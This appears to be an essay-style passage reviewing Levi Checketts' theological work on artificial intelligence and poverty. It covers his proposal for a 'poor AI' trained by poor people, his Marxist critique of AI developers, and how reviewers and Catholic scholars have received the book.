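Checketts' advice to call AI calculating machinery makes sense if he is right that the word "intelligence" does harm, since nobody thinks less of a person for being slower at arithmetic than a pocket calculator. But he hasn't followed it himself in the subtitle of his book, *Artificial Intelligence and the Experience of Poverty*. A new name would also do little for someone whose benefits a computer has wrongly stopped. Regulation might help that person more, but he proposes no specific rule.

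Checketts has more to say about the churches. He thinks they can refuse or set terms for "enrolment", which is what actor-network theorists call recruiting allies for a technology. Christianity has about two billion nominal members, more than a billion of them Catholic, and he writes that AI cannot succeed without them. He admits that society and many Catholics have ignored the Church on contraception, abortion and unjust economic structures, so he wants it to use its remaining goodwill to win over technology executives, regulators, engineers, politicians and teachers.

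Two billion people who rarely act together have little leverage over a software company. A Catholic hospital group that buys scheduling software has more, because it can write conditions into the contract or choose another supplier. Checketts doesn't mention purchasing in the article, but it may be the easiest way for the Church to do what he recommends.

To decide which AI to support, Checketts borrows the idea of a "sociotechnical imaginary" from Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and society. The term means a shared picture of a good future that guides how a society receives new technology. He thinks the Christian picture should be the kingdom of God, where nations live in peace and the hungry have enough to eat. He thinks Christians should denounce AI that deepens inequality and endorse AI that helps the powerful and the oppressed understand each other.

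He offers a simpler test in Living Lutheran's *AI and the image of God*, an interview about the book. He says Christians should ask who benefits. They should pause if the poor don't clearly benefit, resist if others benefit at the expense of the poor, and take drastic steps if the poor suffer further harm. This test is easier to apply, except when a technology helps some poor people and harms others. For example, a free translation app may help a migrant talk to a doctor but also put a badly paid interpreter out of work.

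### An AI that learns from poor people

The article's most ambitious proposal is to train AI on what poor people say about their own lives. This follows from Checketts's "preferential option of the poor". If poor people's understanding should come first, AI should learn from it too.

Checketts's model is a website unrelated to AI. The theologian Marcella Althaus-Reid, who called it "the archives from hell", described how it sold the "dreams" of several Argentinian transvestites, who got by through prostitution and faced violence because of their sexuality and gender. Rich visitors paid for stories they would never otherwise hear, so the poor gained something too. The site also brought poor people's voices together, and Checketts, following Althaus-Reid, compares this to the Eucharist, the shared meal at the centre of Catholic worship.

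Checketts suggests that AI could treat the words of poor people as authoritative and so express their pain better. If it learned only from their data, it might correct biases in favour of the rich. It could also be used to ask poor people broad questions and learn more about how they think. He has most hope for an AI that poor people train for their own use, which might come to have the authority that powerful voices have now. He considers this more reasonable than trying to make a machine think like a person, but admits that funders would see no obvious profit in it.

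Data would be a difficulty as well as money. If 10,000 poor people each recorded ten hours of speech at 150 words a minute, they would produce 900 million words. The leading language models train on trillions, so developers would probably adjust an existing model with the recordings, and it would keep much of what it had learned from everyone else. The project would also lose something Checketts likes about the website, where visitors paid to hear a particular person. A language model would mix that person's words with those of thousands of others.

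### What the book keeps and adds

According to the article's author note, Checketts was already expanding it into a book. He told Living Lutheran that the idea came from a talk he gave at Union Theological Seminary in New York. Some engineers in Silicon Valley were calling AI a new god, and one person had founded a church to worship it. Checketts argued that if people picture God as a very powerful computer and believe humans are made in God's image, they will see the most dignity in people who think like computers. He thought this was especially dangerous for neurodivergent people.

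The book keeps the central argument about intelligence and dignity. It also still discusses Leibniz, Turing and *Parasite*, according to *How do we help a broken world?*, a long summary by the mathematician Mayla Boguslav for AI and Faith. The account of poverty is fuller. Checketts now defines poverty as "scarcity or insecurity of necessary resources" and describes it through four features: lack of resources, cultivated tastes, a survival mentality and economic consciousness. He also points out the paradox that the worst off are bound to be people whose lives cannot be put into words. This is a serious problem for his proposal, because an AI that learns from testimony will learn only from people who can testify.

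The book's biggest addition is a Marxist account of what AI developers stand to gain. In the article, Checketts argues that researchers mistake their own way of thinking for intelligence in general, which could be an honest error. According to AI and Faith's summary, he argues in the book's third chapter that companies profit by selling things for more than they cost to make. Wages are part of that cost, so owners gain when machines replace workers. He thinks this interest also biases calculations that developers present as neutral.

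If he is right, hiring programmers who grew up poor wouldn't change much, because they would work for the same owners under the same pressure to cut costs. This strengthens the argument as a criticism of companies, but it adds less to the argument about minds, since an idea of intelligence can be profitable and still be correct.

Checketts also writes much more about material harm, including lost jobs, biased algorithms, the struggle for rare-earth minerals, heavy energy use, and the poor people whom companies treat as expendable when preparing training data. He complains that donors give to "AI safety" instead of poverty relief. The book's description on the publisher's page also includes the psychological claim that AI meets a need for "others" from whom people can distinguish themselves without feeling guilty about the poor. This claim seems hard to test.

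Checketts is more careful in his interview with AI and Faith. He fears that if people value what AI does, officials will find it easier to justify policies that hurt those who can't do the same. This worries him more than the idea that people will treat the poor like old computers. As an example, he says that American society treats welfare fraud as far worse than wage theft, and so accepts automated welfare systems even when they harm the poor. Researchers could study how officials justify such policies more easily than a general change in what people mean by "intelligence", for instance by reading officials' defenses of these systems.

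He has also changed his emphasis when discussing dignity. In the article he mostly tried to widen the idea of intelligence to include the poor, but he later told Living Lutheran that the Bible never makes intelligence a condition of dignity. This position is better because it doesn't require him to show that poor people think differently from anyone else.

### Building a "poor AI"

In the fifth chapter Checketts imagines an AI built around the perspective of poor people through participatory design, which means designing a technology together with the people it will affect. His article had concentrated on training, but he told AI and Faith that poor people would be involved in every step, from funding and research to training and implementation. Poor people who supply their stories can't do much to stop engineers from using those stories to build a fraud detector unless they also have a say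 over the funding.

As the plan became more detailed, Checketts became less confident in it. In a footnote to the article, he wrote that a genuinely "poor" AI might be a morally admirable solution. In 2024 he told Living Lutheran that he doubted it could be done, and that the exercise was useful mainly for showing what it would take to consider the poor seriously in our decisions. He also told AI and Faith that the idea makes poverty look like a mathematical problem, when people already have the resources to deal with it but lack the will.

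In an April 2025 lecture, Checketts raised a more basic doubt about whether AI could ever fit a society that didn't run on profit, since all AI has to turn values into quantities it can calculate. This returns to his original complaint about calculation. It is also hard to reconcile with the hope he expressed in 2022 for an AI that poor people train themselves, because if no AI can fit such a society, it makes little difference who builds it.

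Checketts still sees value in more modest uses of AI. In the AI and Faith interview he mentions European Union funding for projects meant to improve factory safety, crop yields and help for the elderly. He was more impressed by AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, than by the same company's victory at the board game Go, because he thinks AI should do tedious technical work that people need done.

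In the book, Checketts also criticizes his own tradition more strongly. He argues that neither Catholic social teaching nor liberation theology examines what poor people say when they aren't talking to the rich. But he takes his idea of a good society from two liberation theologians, Sobrino and Ellacuría. In their "civilization of poverty", as AI and Faith describes it, meeting everyone's needs comes before making a profit. Checketts admits that this vision is as utopian as the dreams of AI's promoters, but considers it truer to Christianity.

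### What reviewers have said

The most detailed criticism appeared in January 2026, in the same journal as the article. The reviewer, a theologian at Fordham University, calls the first two chapters excellent on the history and assumptions of AI and thinks undergraduates could read them. She objects that Checketts doesn't address the likelihood that some poor people would express and even embrace bourgeois values.

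This criticism is only partly fair to the article. Checketts discusses false consciousness in it at some length, and he cites a finding that attitudes to the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, followed ethnic background more closely than income, so he knew that poor people disagree with one another.

But false consciousness is a weak answer to the objection, because nothing a poor person says could then count against Checketts. He can say that a woman on a low income has learned from experience if she supports welfare and from the rich if she opposes it.

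Participatory design makes this a practical problem. A benefits office might ask twelve claimants to help design its software, and seven of them might want stricter fraud checks because they think their neighbours are cheating. If the designers agree, they may build another system that cuts off honest people, but refusing means claiming to understand poverty better than the seven do. The designers could at least tell the group how many honest claims the checks would stop, and then ask again. If the seven still wanted the checks, Checketts would have to decide whether he really values poor people's judgment above everyone else's.

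The Fordham reviewer also thinks Checketts would have been less pessimistic about theology if he had drawn on Black, womanist and mujerista writers. Womanist theologians start from the experience of Black women, and mujerista theologians from that of Latinas in the United States. Checketts cites the womanist ethicist Emilie Townes in the article, but only in a footnote about powerful groups taking over the culture of others, with white appropriation of Black music as his example. He could reply that professors of womanist theology are no longer poor either, if they ever were, but the same is true of him, and he still thinks he can write usefully about poverty.

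Her last criticism is that the book may end up, like Pope Leo XIII in 1891, appealing to the owners of capital to treat workers better. Checketts wants poor people to tell their stories and the upper classes to listen in silence, without assuming a few stories give them the full picture. He thinks the main obstacle to ending poverty is a lack of will, so he has to persuade people with money to act or find a way to make them. He doesn't expect this to be easy. In the 2025 lecture he said the powerful would probably not give up their position, and in the book he recalls the Luddites, the English workers who broke machines and whose movement the authorities crushed. But he says little about why the rich would start listening now.

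Boguslav's review for AI and Faith lends some support to the Fordham reviewer's point. Boguslav, who also interviewed Checketts for the site, highly recommends the book and finds almost nothing wrong with it. She describes his account of capitalism in detail, but concludes that people should stop fighting, listen to each other's stories and help one another, as many did early in the pandemic. If even a sympathetic reader takes away mainly a plea for kindness, Checketts may not have explained clearly enough how he wants the ownership of AI to change.

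The book has reached some other audiences. Veltman (2026) published a two-page review of it in *Missiology*, a journal about Christian mission. A Jesuit institute in Brazil invited Checketts to lecture online on AI and poverty in November 2024. The institute's announcement (IHU, 2024) quotes his passage on the civilization of poverty at length and presents it, without criticism, as an alternative to the AI industry's promises.

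The publisher also prints four endorsements of Checketts' book. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls it "a forceful provocation". Timothy Clancy, a Jesuit philosopher at Gonzaga University, presents "poor AI" as the book's alternative to today's technology, without Checketts' own doubts about it. Another endorsement comes from Sophia Park, the friend who, Checketts told AI and Faith, had urged him to make his own voice clearer. Publishers print endorsements to sell books, so these are weak evidence of what scholars generally think of the book.

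### Who has taken up the article

Checketts' article seems to have drawn little direct criticism. Hong Kong Baptist University's record of it lists nine citations in Scopus, a database of academic publications. A citation can be anything from a long rebuttal to a passing footnote, so the count is a poor measure of how seriously other scholars have taken him.

Green's eighteen-page *Epilogue on AI and Moral Theology: Weaving Threads and Entangling Them Further* (2022) closed the special issue. Its keywords include theological anthropology, the religious study of what a human being is, but not poverty.

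The article's influence is more likely to show in *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which the North American scholars of the AI Research Group for the Centre for Digital Culture wrote at the Vatican's invitation. Gaudet and Herzfeld were among its four lead authors, and the group thanks Checketts in the acknowledgments for taking part in earlier discussions. In the chapter on Catholic social teaching, the group asks who benefits from AI and who is left out, and wants Christians to judge it with people on the margins in mind. The group also thinks it may be possible to build AI that serves local communities, but says this would mean moving away from the huge corporate systems that AI now depends on.

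All of this is close to what Checketts thinks, but the group doesn't cite him in that discussion. He may have influenced his colleagues in conversation, or they may all have drawn on the same Catholic teaching. The group also writes about the poor mainly as people whom AI might exclude or exploit, and doesn't take up his claim that engineers have built a privileged idea of intelligence into the technology.
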